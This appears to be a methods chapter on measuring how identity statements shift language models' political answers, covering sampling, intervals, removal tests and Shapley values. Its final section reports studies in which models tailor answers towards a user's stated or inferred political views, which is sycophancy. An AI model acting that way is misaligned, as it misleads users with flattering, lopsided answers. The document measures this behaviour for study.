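When the software reports token probabilities, a tester can measure a model's tendency to give each answer without drawing hundreds of samples. The complication is that several tokens can express the same answer. To estimate support for Trump after "In 2016, I voted for", Argyle and colleagues added the probabilities of "Donald", "donald", "DONALD", "Trump", "trump" and "TRUMP". They did the same for the other candidates, then rescaled the totals so that they summed to 1. With two candidates, Trump and Clinton, the calculation is

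$$P(\text{Trump})=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}p(t)}{\sum_{t\in T}p(t)+\sum_{t\in C}p(t)},$$

where $T$ and $C$ are the sets of tokens that stand for each candidate. Software usually returns the logarithms of the probabilities, so the tester has to convert them back before adding.

If the Trump tokens have a total probability of 0.55 and the Clinton tokens 0.25, the normalised figure for Trump is 0.55/0.80, or about 69%. The tester should also report the remaining 0.20, which belongs to continuations such as "the" or "nobody". If the two candidates together accounted for only 0.03, the normalised figure could still be 69%, even though the model would almost never write either name.

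The first token can't distinguish between answers that begin the same way, such as "strongly favor" and "strongly oppose" in the minimum-wage question. The tester can either label each option with a different letter or calculate the probability of the whole answer by multiplying the probability of "strongly" by the probability of "favor" after "strongly".

Researchers need to sample answers when the developer does not release token probabilities, when the answer is free text, or when the model reasons before it answers. In the last case, the probability of "A" immediately after the question does not reflect the model's reasoning, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that making models write an answer before choosing an option systematically changed their scores. Each sample should come from a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

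The temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is, also affects how often each answer appears. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Argyle and colleagues used 0.7 to generate text, and at that setting a model that gives one of two single-token answers a probability of 80% would produce it about 88% of the time. At 0 the software picks the most probable token every time, so an answer with a probability of 51% appears roughly 100% of the time, and 200 repetitions add almost no information beyond the first.

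### Calculating the shift and the spread

Let $s_D$, $s_R$ and $s_0$ be the percentages of answers that support a policy under the Democratic, Republican and baseline prompts. Then

$$\text{shift}_D=s_D-s_0,\qquad \text{shift}_R=s_R-s_0,$$

$$\text{spread}=s_D-s_R=\text{shift}_D-\text{shift}_R.$$

In an invented example, a model supports a higher minimum wage in 60% of baseline answers, 85% of answers under the Democratic prompt and 20% under the Republican one. The tester has drawn 200 answers to each prompt. The 95% interval for the spread is

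$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{200}+\frac{0.20\times0.80}{200}}\approx\pm0.074,$$

or 7.4 percentage points either side. Replacing one of the two terms with the baseline's gives the intervals for the shifts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic shift | 85 − 60 | +25 points | ±8.4 |
| Republican shift | 20 − 60 | −40 points | ±8.8 |
| Partisan spread | 85 − 20 | 65 points | ±7.4 |

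The baseline and its sampling error cancel out of the spread. Treating the errors of the two shifts as independent would count the baseline's error twice and give an interval of 12.1 points. Halving the correct interval would take four times as many samples.

The Republican shift is 1.6 times the Democratic one, but the baseline left only 40 points of room for the upward Democratic shift and 60 for the downward Republican one. Log-odds, $\ln[s/(1-s)]$ with $s$ as a proportion, partly account for this because they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the Democratic shift is +1.33 and the Republican shift is −1.79, a ratio of about 1.35, so some asymmetry remains, but less than in percentage points.

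For answers on a scale, the same formulas work with averages in place of percentages. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured liberal–conservative gaps of 0.61 and 1.48 on a five-point scale, or 15% and 37% of the distance from one end to the other.

### What the interval leaves out

The 7.4 points cover only the random variation from sampling answers to these exact prompts. Reading the token probabilities directly would shrink the interval to zero, but the tester would still know only the effect of one sentence on one question.

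*Navigating the digital spectrum* separates the two kinds of variation with a standard formula. If $C$ is the score and $s$ is a particular version of the prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid s)]+\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]).$$

The first term is the randomness of the answers to a fixed prompt, and the second is how much the average answer changes from prompt to prompt. More samples per prompt give a better estimate of each prompt's average, but they don't reduce the differences between those averages.

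To estimate the effect of wording, the tester repeats the experiment with paraphrases. Suppose five versions of the identity statements, with 200 answers per prompt, give spreads of 65, 52, 71, 58 and 74 points. The mean is 64 and the standard deviation is 9.1. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five and multiplying by 2.78, the t-value for five observations, gives a 95% interval of about 11 points either side of the mean. Even unlimited answers to the same five wordings would only reduce that margin to about 10 points, so adding wordings is more useful than collecting more answers. With three wordings, as in the prompt set above, the multiplier rises to 4.3 and the interval becomes very rough.

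The question and its answer scale need paraphrases as well. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which measures models' reactions to politicians' social media posts, uses five multiple-choice wordings, asking about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. Aldahoul and colleagues' data suggest how much wording can change the answers. Median agreement between runs was above 0.95 when they repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0, but agreement with the original answers averaged 0.77 across 33 models when they changed the instruction from "pretend you are a US voter" to wordings such as "imagine". They call the positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, which overstates the stability. The average also excludes models that declined to take a side on more than half of the questions under any of the wordings.

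The choice of questions often adds even more uncertainty. If 20 questions have spreads with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval for their average is about 14 points either side, no matter how many answers the tester draws. Answers to questions on the same topic tend to shift together, so six questions about abortion provide less information than six about different subjects. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues allowed for this by grouping their results by topic, two of their 40 framing effects were no longer statistically significant.

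A bootstrap can combine these sources of error in one interval. The tester randomly draws topics from the list and then paraphrases, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the average spread. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. This procedure is necessary when the claim is about "political opinions" in general rather than the minimum wage alone.

### How much positions vary by topic and format

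Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and answer 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters. The results depended heavily on the task. Most models fell between the parties on bills, but all were on the Democratic side in the survey. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal in the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. The prompts assigned a different role for each task, so format alone may not explain the reversal.

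Positions also varied by topic. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. The researchers conclude that models look moderate overall because strong positions on different topics cancel out. Their survey results support this only weakly, because there were few strongly conservative positions to offset the liberal ones. Counting each model on each issue separately, about half of all positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

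They measure inconsistency by scoring each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, so it depends only on the mix of answers. The models' average of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 to about 73%. A model with moderate views could score as highly inconsistent because the survey offers no moderate answers. For bills and court cases, the researchers scored whether a model sided with the typical Republican or Democratic vote. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases. The researchers suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one.

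The lean was milder in conversation. The researchers gave five newer models political questions that US users had asked ChatGPT. The judges rated between 64% and 80% of the new answers as neutral, and liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. For Grok 4.1 Fast, 20.4% of answers were liberal and 13.4% conservative. That difference is only 7 points, but Grok also had one of the lowest shares of neutral answers, which a tester who reports only the average would miss.

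Röttger and colleagues studied a more specific realistic use, requests for help with writing. They combined 3,916 templates from real users' prompts, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Each issue appeared in a neutral form and with "being a good idea", "being a bad idea" or similar words added. They gave ten models a sample of 636,000 of the resulting prompts. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took one stance in at least half of the texts it wrote from the neutral form. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of them its usual stance was positive or negative rather than neutral. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language.

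The models usually wrote what the user asked for. GPT-4o-mini consistently took the requested side on 167 issues when asked for a positive text and on 197 when asked for a negative one, though it often mentioned the other side. Across issues, the more often models wrote purely positive texts by default, the less often they wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.58). Identity statements may also have less effect when they run against a model's default, which is a reason to include questions with different baselines.

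On the 20 issues that matched iSideWith's questions, the models' average distance was 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. The volunteers may not represent either party, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics. The prompts contained no identity statements, so these figures describe the baseline. Putting "I am a Republican" or "I am a Democrat" before the same templates would measure the shift in a realistic task, averaged over a thousand wordings of the request.

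## Removing one identifier at a time

Testing a whole identity statement, such as Törnberg and Schimmel's "As a conservative Republican", cannot show which of its words shifted the answers. The natural next step is to delete one word and repeat the test. However, a word often influences the answers even when deleting it barely changes them, because the remaining words can convey much the same information.

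### Ways to take a statement apart

A *leave-one-out test* starts with the full identity statement, removes one identifier and measures the change in the answers. An *add-one-in test* starts with the baseline prompt and adds one identifier. A *full factorial test* runs every combination, from no identifiers to all of them.

Stating or omitting party, ideology and candidate preference gives eight combinations. The minimum-wage prompt set above already contains five of them on the Republican side. The tester needs to add only "I am a Republican and a conservative", "I am a conservative and a Trump voter" and "I am a Republican, a conservative and a Trump voter".

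The number of combinations doubles with each extra identifier. Ten identifiers make 1,024 combinations, but the leave-one-out and add-one-in tests together need only 22 prompts.

Deleting an identifier also shortens the prompt. To check whether the length matters, the tester can also run a version that replaces the identifier with an irrelevant one, such as "a swimmer". Each comparison should use the same paraphrase on both sides, because wording also affects the model's answers. The tester calculates the difference within each paraphrase and then averages the differences.

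### An example with overlapping identifiers

In this invented example, a model answers a question under all eight combinations of party (P), ideology (I) and candidate preference (C). Each figure is the percentage of answers that agree with the conservative position.

| Identifiers in the prompt | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| P | 80% |
| I | 78% |
| C | 82% |
| P and I | 85% |
| P and C | 86% |
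| I and C | 85% |
| P, I and C | 87% |

Removing party from the full statement lowers agreement from 87% to 85%. Removing ideology lowers it by one point, and removing candidate preference lowers it by two. In this leave-one-out test, each identifier seems to have almost no effect, even though the full statement moves the answers by 37 points. In the add-one-in test, each seems to have a large effect. Party alone adds 30 points, ideology 28 and candidate preference 32. These add up to 90 points, far more than the full statement's 37.

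Both tests are accurate, but they measure different things. The leave-one-out test measures what an identifier adds when the others are present, and here the others already supply most of the information. By Gallup's figures, only about 6% of American conservatives are Democrats, so adding "Republican" to a prompt that already contains "conservative" rules out few additional Democrats.

In the leave-one-out test, an identifier that has no effect on its own can look the same as ideology. Suppose the full statement also included "a swimmer", and deleting it left agreement at 87%, as small a loss as from deleting ideology. Only the add-one-in test would distinguish the two, because "I am a conservative" alone raises agreement to 78%, while "I am a swimmer" alone would leave it at about 50%.

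Some of the overlap comes from the percentage scale, because adding all three separate effects to the baseline would put agreement at 140%, which is impossible. On the log-odds scale, adding the three effects predicts agreement of about 98%, well above the observed 87%, so the ceiling at 100% does not explain all of the overlap. The observed 87% may also be accurate. If 87% of conservative, Trump-voting Republicans hold the position, a further identifier should add nothing.

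A tester can also reverse an identifier instead of removing it, for example by changing "Republican" to "Democrat" while keeping "conservative" and "Trump voter". If agreement falls from 87% to 70%, the model was using the party label, even though deleting it lowered agreement by only two points. The model may be reacting to the unusual combination of a conservative Democrat who voted for Trump, but the drop still shows that it doesn't always ignore party when the other two identifiers are present.

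### Sharing out the effect

Researchers sometimes remove identifiers one after another without restoring any. In the example, removing party, then ideology, then candidate preference reduces the shift by 2, 3 and 32 points, respectively. In the reverse order, removing candidate preference reduces it by 2 points, ideology by 5 and party by 30. Whichever identifier is removed last appears to account for most of the shift.

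The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deals with this by averaging each identifier's effect over every possible order. For each order, the tester starts from the baseline, adds the identifiers one by one and records how many points the result changes with each addition.

| Order of adding | Party | Ideology | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, I, C | 30 | 5 | 2 |
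| P, C, I | 30 | 1 | 6 |
| I, P, C | 7 | 28 | 2 |
| I, C, P | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| C, P, I | 4 | 1 | 32 |
| C, I, P | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Average | 12.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 |

As proportions, the Shapley values are 0.125, 0.110 and 0.135. They add up to 0.37, the full shift. In general, if $v(S)$ is the agreement when the prompt contains the set of identifiers $S$, and there are $n$ identifiers in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of identifier $i$ is

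$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The orders here are orders of steps in the calculation, not of words in the prompt. If "a Republican and a conservative" and "a conservative and a Republican" give different answers, the tester should average the two before starting the calculation.

A Shapley value divides credit fairly among the identifiers, but it does not predict the result of any single experiment. Party's value is 12.5 points, but deleting party reduces the shift by 2 points and adding it alone increases the shift by 30. The values also depend on which identifiers the tester chose to list. If the statement also contained "I identify with the GOP", party would share its credit with a near-copy, and its value would fall although the model had not changed.

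With many identifiers, the tester can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Fifty random orders of ten identifiers need fewer than 400 different prompts, compared with 1,024 for the full factorial.

Sampling error is a bigger problem for removals than for the partisan spread because the differences are smaller. With 200 answers per prompt, the 95% interval around the two-point loss from removing party extends 6.8 points either side. The tester would need about 4,700 answers per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point loss. Where the software reports token probabilities, reading them directly takes much less computation.

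### Predicting the vote with GPT-3

The best-known removal test used GPT-3, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Argyle and colleagues wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in the 2016 ANES. It had up to ten elements:

- race or ethnicity
- gender
- age
- ideology
- party identification
- interest in politics
- church attendance
- whether the person discussed politics with family and friends
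- feelings on seeing the American flag
- state of residence

Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence about the person's 2016 vote. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave the two main candidates, counted anything above 50% as a vote for that candidate, and checked the result against the respondent's own report. GPT-3 matched 87% of respondents overall. It matched 97% of strong partisans, 87% of independents who leaned towards a party, 74% of weak partisans, and only 62% of pure independents, who lean neither way. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on people whose vote can nearly be predicted from their party identification alone.

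The researchers then removed elements one or two at a time, and also tried backstories with a single element. GPT-3 could predict the vote from either party or ideology, and party worked better. No single element accounted for all of the full backstory's accuracy. Including state or political interest made the predictions slightly worse.

GPT-3 could still predict votes from the eight elements that remained after both party and ideology were removed. Argyle and colleagues write that this combination was more accurate than any single element. Taken literally, that includes party, so race, church attendance, patriotism and the rest would together predict votes better than party alone. They may have meant only any one of the eight, and the text gives no figure to settle it. On either reading, the prompt still contained political information without the two labels.

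The test's 50% cutoff may make removing an identifier look less harmful than it is. GPT-3 gave a 29-year-old strong Republican from Louisiana a 96% chance of voting for Trump, and a 26-year-old weak Republican from Arkansas a 77% chance. The test counts both as Trump votes. If removing an identifier had cut the first figure from 96% to 55%, the agreement score would not have changed. To find out whether an identifier affects the model, a tester should compare the probabilities themselves.

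The other feature is that the test measures accuracy. If removing an identifier makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. This matters less to a pollster, who wants accurate predictions, than to someone studying how the model responds to party.

Accuracy is also well above zero without a backstory. GPT-3 then makes the same prediction for everybody. About 48% of the 2016 respondents who chose a major-party candidate reported voting for Trump, so predicting Clinton every time would match about 52%. The full backstory therefore adds about 35 points, and testers should compare the accuracy lost with each removal to that gain.

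### Party and ideology in other vote simulations

*ElectionSim* (2024), a system that simulates voters with language-model agents, removed the party and ideology tags separately. On questions about voting, its main score was 74.67 without party and 79.70 without ideology, so removing party lowered the score more. The researchers also conclude that ideology matters more for accuracy across all questions, but their results only partly support this. One overall score was lower without ideology (53.48, versus 54.23 without party), while the other was lower without party (73.48, versus 74.18 without ideology). Both differences are under one point.

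*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) predicted how members of the parliament voted, starting with only the member's name as a baseline and then adding one attribute at a time. Adding the national party gave a score of 0.722, and adding the European political group, an alliance of national parties, gave 0.718. Either was nearly as good as adding every attribute.

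National party and European group overlap as identifiers, because a member's national party usually determines the group. Removing one identifier at a time from the full description might well have made both look unimportant. The name is an identifier too, since a model's training data may include text about the politician. Adding all the attributes still improved predictions for members about whom the model already had information, so the name did not make the attributes redundant.

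### Keeping only the label or only the description

An identity statement often combines a label with a belief. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, tested which part of the statement changes a model's answers. Their Republican prompt began "You are a Republican and believe that the government should provide fewer services" and then expressed support for the free market. The Democratic prompt expressed support for more services to ensure an adequate standard of living.

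The models rated their agreement with twelve statements from political compass tests, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The researchers classed six statements as expressing Republican values (for example, that abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is in danger) and six as expressing Democratic values (for example, that same-sex couples should be able to adopt). Each model rated each statement 100 times, in a new conversation each time.

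With no identity in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged −1.53 on the Republican statements and +2.43 on the Democratic ones. The Republican prompt moved these averages to +0.90 and −0.54. The Democratic prompt moved them much less, to −2.54 and +2.84, partly because +2.43 was already close to the top of the scale. The researchers call movement towards a group's own values *ingroup bias* and movement away from the other side's values *outgroup bias*. Outgroup bias was larger than ingroup bias for both identities.

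They then split the prompts into two versions, one with only the label ("You are a Republican") and one with only the description (a sentence beginning "You believe"). The table shows the shift from the baseline in points on the agreement scale.

| Prompt | Republican identity: Republican / Democratic statements | Democratic identity: Republican / Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| Label and description | +2.43 / −2.97 | −1.02 / +0.41 |
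| Label only | +2.59 / −3.24 | −0.91 / +0.38 |
| Description only | +0.47 / −0.87 | −0.36 / +0.05 |

Removing the description made the Republican shifts slightly larger, while removing the label reduced them by more than two thirds. The sizes of the two shifts add up to 5.40 points with the full Republican prompt, 5.83 with only the label and 1.34 with only the description. The Shapley values are about 4.9 for the label and 0.5 for the description, so the label accounts for over 90% of the total. Only the description-only version had much smaller effects than the full prompt, although the paper's main text describes both reduced versions this way.

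However, the choice of statements favours the label. The description concerns public services and markets, while seven of the twelve statements concern other subjects, such as marijuana, civil liberties and homosexuality. The label "Republican" is relevant to all twelve. The description might have done much better with twelve statements about welfare and taxes, though partly because it would have revealed the answers.

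The description's contribution also depended on its wording. For this model, the original description added nothing to the Republican label's shift of 5.83 points, but two others that Dong and colleagues tried alongside the label increased it. One, adapted from a dictionary, mentioned conservative ideas, tradition and smaller government, and raised the shift to 6.19 points. The other, from political science literature, called for cuts to welfare benefits and a foreign policy centred on national interests, and raised it to 7.06.

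They also gave GPT-4o both complete identities at once, in both orders. It averaged +2.03 on the Democratic statements and −1.56 on the Republican ones, close to its averages with no identity. If the two identities had influenced it equally, the averages would have been near +1.15 and −0.82, halfway between the results for each identity alone. The researchers treat this as further evidence of GPT-4o's liberal default. The result also shows why a reversal test should change one identifier and still describe a coherent person. A person can be a conservative Democrat, but nobody is fully committed to both parties, and a model may respond to such a prompt as if it contained neither label.

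### The effect of removal depends on the outcome

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, removed political information from personas based on the 2020 ANES. A full persona included lists of people and groups the respondent loved or hated, a party identification and a past vote. The researchers removed the lists first, then also the party identification, and finally the vote too. Every version included the respondent's ideology, demographics and the issues they considered most important.

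Before interacting on a simulated social network, the personas answered a questionnaire about how warmly they felt towards each party, which character traits they attributed to its members, and whether they would follow those members online. Removing the lists sharply reduced the gap in warmth but did not affect the attributed traits or willingness to follow. Those changed only when party was also removed.

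Removing the lists affected warmth because it removed answer leakage. The researchers had built the lists from the survey's own warmth ratings, turning ratings of 90 or more out of 100 into "love" and ratings of 10 or less into "hate". Describing a persona as loving Democrats therefore told the model how to rate them.

The results for traits and following are harder to interpret because the removals were cumulative. The researchers conclude that party identification determines whom the personas say they will follow. But they removed the lists first, while party was still in the prompt, and then removed party as well. If both gave the model the same information about friends and enemies, removing the lists would appear to have no effect and removing party would appear to have a large one, simply because party was removed second. Removing party while keeping the lists would settle the question.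 Michailidis and colleagues report separate removals for one outcome, the links between parties in the simulated network, and recommend that other researchers report both separate and cumulative effects.

The researchers also added an irrelevant preference to the personas, giving half "You love soccer" and half "You hate soccer". This did not reduce political division in the simulated network. As they removed the political statements, however, the network became more divided between soccer lovers and soccer haters, even though the soccer sentences had not changed. Removing one identifier in a leave-one-out test can therefore also increase the influence of the others.

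### What a model does when a cue is missing

Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this adjustment in the most detail, in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas, 500 from each of 28 countries, and matched each one to a real respondent in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each persona, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

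Each persona had 31 cues: the country, nine facts about the person's background and circumstances, and 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. None of the cues gave the person's party or left–right placement. The study is therefore evidence about how models use overlapping cues in general, but it does not show how much a party label matters.

To find out which cues mattered, the researchers used a regression to predict the answers to each question from the 31 attributes. They calculated the variation these attributes explained as a share of the total variation in real people's answers. This share averaged 0.617 for Gemini, 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.192 for the real respondents. They then used Shapley values to divide the explained variation among the cues.

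Suchecki and Florès calculated their Shapley values by adding and removing variables in the regression, using answers to the complete persona. The values in the invented example instead come from running the model on every combination of identifiers. The regression-based values show which cues are associated with the answers, but confirming that the model depends on a cue requires removing it from the prompt.

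The most influential identifier was often the one closest in meaning to the question, so an identifier that seems unimportant on one question may have the most influence on another. In GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variation. Among real respondents, it accounted for 14%, and country mattered most.

In an early masking run, the researchers withheld the leading cue for each question. The cue that had ranked second then became the strongest predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. This would usually happen even if the model gave each remaining cue the same weight as before. Suchecki and Florès consider the result their most direct evidence that the model works down an ordered list of cues, substituting the next one when the first is missing, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest.

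The main masking experiment has a better control. GPT-5-mini answered each question for 1,000 personas, once with the complete persona and once without its three leading cues. Removing those three of the 31 cues cut the explained variation by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230. The researchers also used the other 28 cues alone to predict the answers given with the complete persona, and these explained 0.184. The same 28 cues explained 0.230 after the removal, so the model had begun to rely on them more.

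That extra reliance made up for only about 19% of the loss. The three missing cues had accounted for 0.243 that the others could not explain, and the increase was 0.046. In the invented example, by contrast, removing any one identifier leaves at least 35 of the 37 points. Models do substitute one cue for another, but the extent varies, and the remaining cues may not fully make up for those removed.

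The average over all 15 questions also hides large differences between them. After the removal, the explained variation fell to about 10% of its original level on the question about loyalty to the country's leaders. It rose to 126% on the question about whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, where openness to new experiences became the strongest remaining cue.

Two findings apply directly to tests with party labels. The researchers removed the three lines in two ways, by deleting them and by keeping them with the value "not recorded". The explained variation fell to 54% of its original level with deletion and 51% with "not recorded", so the loss of information mattered far more than the shorter prompt. About 53% of individual answers changed after deletion, but about 30% differ even when GPT-5-mini receives the same prompt twice. Every removal test that counts changed answers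 therefore needs a comparison with repeated, identical prompts.

Deleting the best cues made the model's answers more uniform across personas. The most common answer to each question made up 45% of answers with the complete persona and 55% after deletion. A narrow set of answers therefore does not show that the prompt contained enough information.

### What "robust to removal" may claim

A leave-one-out result and an add-one-in result can each be small or large, relative to a threshold the tester sets before the test, so the pair has four possible readings.

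| Loss when removed | Effect when alone | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The identifier affects the answers, but the others can largely replace it |
| Small | Small | The test found no important effect at either extreme |
| Large | Small | The identifier works mainly in combination with others |
| Large | Large | The identifier contributes something that the others do not replace |

The statement "I always vote for my party's candidate" gives no partisan direction alone, but after "I am a Republican" it could change a predicted vote considerably. An identifier that has little effect either alone or alongside all the others may still matter in an intermediate combination, such as with ideology but without candidate preference. Only the factorial test, which covers every combination, would find that effect.

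A claim that the shift is robust to removing an identifier should state what stayed in the prompt, because the remaining text could have replaced what was removed. For example, the claim might read "the shift is robust to removing party when ideology and vote remain." It should also mention religion, race or opinions on issues if those remain. To claim that the shift does not depend on political labels at all, the tester has to remove all of them together.

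A small test will miss most small effects, so a result that is not statistically significant does not establish robustness. The tester should state the largest loss they would consider negligible and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If that limit is three points and the observed loss is two, showing this requires about 9,200 sampled answers per prompt on a single question.

The claim should also name the outcome measured. Accuracy can stay the same when individual answers change, an average can stay the same when answers move in opposite directions, and a yes-or-no prediction can stay the same when its probability changes a lot. A small effect from removing party also doesn't show that the model ignores party. With enough data, a defensible report of the invented example would be: "On this question, removing 'Republican' lowered agreement by 2 points when ideology and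 vote remained. 'Republican' raised agreement by 30 points when it was the only identifier."

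## Separating the user's identity from the user's stated opinion

Removing the word "Republican" from a prompt can show that it changes a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, but not why. If the user names a party but gives no view on wages, the model might infer the user's view and shift its answer towards it, or it might treat the party label as a request to write what a Republican would write. If the user also complains about labour costs, the answer might simply echo the complaint.

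### Three explanations and their predictions

Under *agreement*, the model moves towards a view the user has stated. Under *inference*, it predicts the user's view from the label and moves towards that prediction. Under *role-play*, it treats the label as an instruction to play a part. Agreement and inference are both sycophancy, while role-play is a way of reading the task. The explanations predict different results:

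| What the user discloses | Agreement | Inference | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a Republican" | No shift | Shift towards the usual Republican view | Shift towards the usual Republican view |
| "I am a Republican", plus support for a higher minimum wage | The answer follows the stated view | The answer follows the stated view, which leaves nothing to guess | The answer mostly follows the label |
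| A view on abortion, before a question about guns | No shift on guns | Shift towards the view on guns that usually goes with it | No shift, because the user has named no part to play |

In 2022, Perez and colleagues combined political questions with invented user biographies and found that models tended to give the answer the user would prefer. They also found evidence that training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) then found that a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

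*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that account of where sycophancy comes from. In three datasets of human preferences, the preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average than the rejected ones. But ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### The 2 × 2 design

To separate agreement from inference, a tester needs some prompts with a label but no opinion, and others with an opinion but no label. Adding prompts with both and with neither makes a 2 × 2 design. In this invented example, the label and the opinion are both conservative, and scores run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

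| | No opinion | Conservative opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | −1 | +4 |
| Conservative identity | +3 | +5 |

Identity alone shifts the answer by 4 points, opinion alone by 5, and both together by 6. If the effects simply added up, the two together would shift it by 9. The *interaction* is the difference between the actual and the expected result. With $s_0$ for the baseline score, $s_I$ for identity alone, $s_O$ for opinion alone and $s_{IO}$ for both,

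$$\text{interaction}=s_{IO}-s_I-s_O+s_0=5-3-4+(-1)=-3.$$

Identity adds 4 points when the user has given no opinion but only 1 point when the user has, so the combination is *sub-additive*. This pattern is expected if the model uses the identity label to infer the user's opinion, because a stated opinion makes the label less informative. A score close to the end of the scale could also produce the pattern, though +5 is well short of the end. The signs reverse when the identity and opinion are both liberal, so the tester should flip those scores before averaging the two sides.

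The formula requires signed scores, because averaging the sizes of the shifts without their direction makes almost any pair of signals look sub-additive. Suppose a conservative label moves an answer 3 points right and a liberal opinion moves it 3 points left. If the effects add exactly, the answer doesn't move, but a tester who ignored direction would expect a shift of 6 points. Random variation can create the same false impression. If two irrelevant sentences each change answers by 2 points on average, in either direction, both together might also change them by about 2 points, which looks like half of the expected 4 even though neither sentence has a systematic effect.

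### Identity and opinion in 13 models

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, from August 2026, applies this design to American politics. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas, 15 in each of 30 areas such as trade, paid leave and nuclear policy. GPT-4.1 also wrote a short news item for each dilemma, with evidence for both sides. In one, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20% after a city raises its minimum wage, but 12% of small businesses move to neighbouring areas. The tested model had to give an opinion on the news item in at most 200 words.

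The identities were the nine groups in Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology, which range from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The system prompt contained a profile of the user's group. The user's message contained a news item followed by the user's opinion, a first-person argument for one side. Three judge models scored each answer from −10 to +10, and the researchers averaged the scores and subtracted the baseline.

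All 13 models shifted towards the side of the user's group when given only the user's identity. The largest shifts, from Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7, reached 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. The user had given no opinion about the news item, so agreement with a stated opinion cannot explain these shifts.

Opinion alone moved most models towards the user's argument, but often not the models that identity had moved most. The researchers measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its answers to right-leaning and left-leaning versions of a signal. These three models show the contrast:

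| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means that it moved away from the user's argument, so a sycophancy test based only on stated opinions would have rated it as robust. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76, meaning that models more susceptible to the user's identity were usually less susceptible to the user's stated opinion. Low susceptibility to identity therefore does not imply low susceptibility to opinion. With so few models, the strength of the relationship is uncertain (95% interval roughly −0.3 to −0.9).

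More conservative labels did not always produce larger shifts. Six models shifted 1.2 to 4.0 points less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the group furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives. In the answers the researchers inspected, these models tended to describe Faith and Flag Conservatives rather than adopt their outlook.

When the user stated both an identity and an opinion, the average size of the shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The sum of the two separate shifts ranged from 6.6 to 10.5. The researchers conclude that the signals combine sub-additively, but they averaged the sizes of the shifts without regard to direction, which favours that conclusion. They found the same when the identity and the opinion pointed the same way (5.4 to 6.4 points). That comparison avoids the problem of opposite shifts cancelling out, but not that of random variation.

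The judges also flagged answers that were lopsided in specific ways, and in those flags the effects do add together. The last column applies the interaction formula to the reported percentages.

| Answers that ... | Baseline | Identity | Opinion | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat one side as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% | −1 point |
| leave out one side's facts | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% | 0 points |

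The effects on the answers' political position may still be sub-additive, but showing this would require an analysis of signed scores. Stating the user's identity led to fewer answers flagged as visibly lopsided than stating the user's opinion did, even in models whose position the identity had clearly shifted, so users would find that kind of sycophancy harder to notice.

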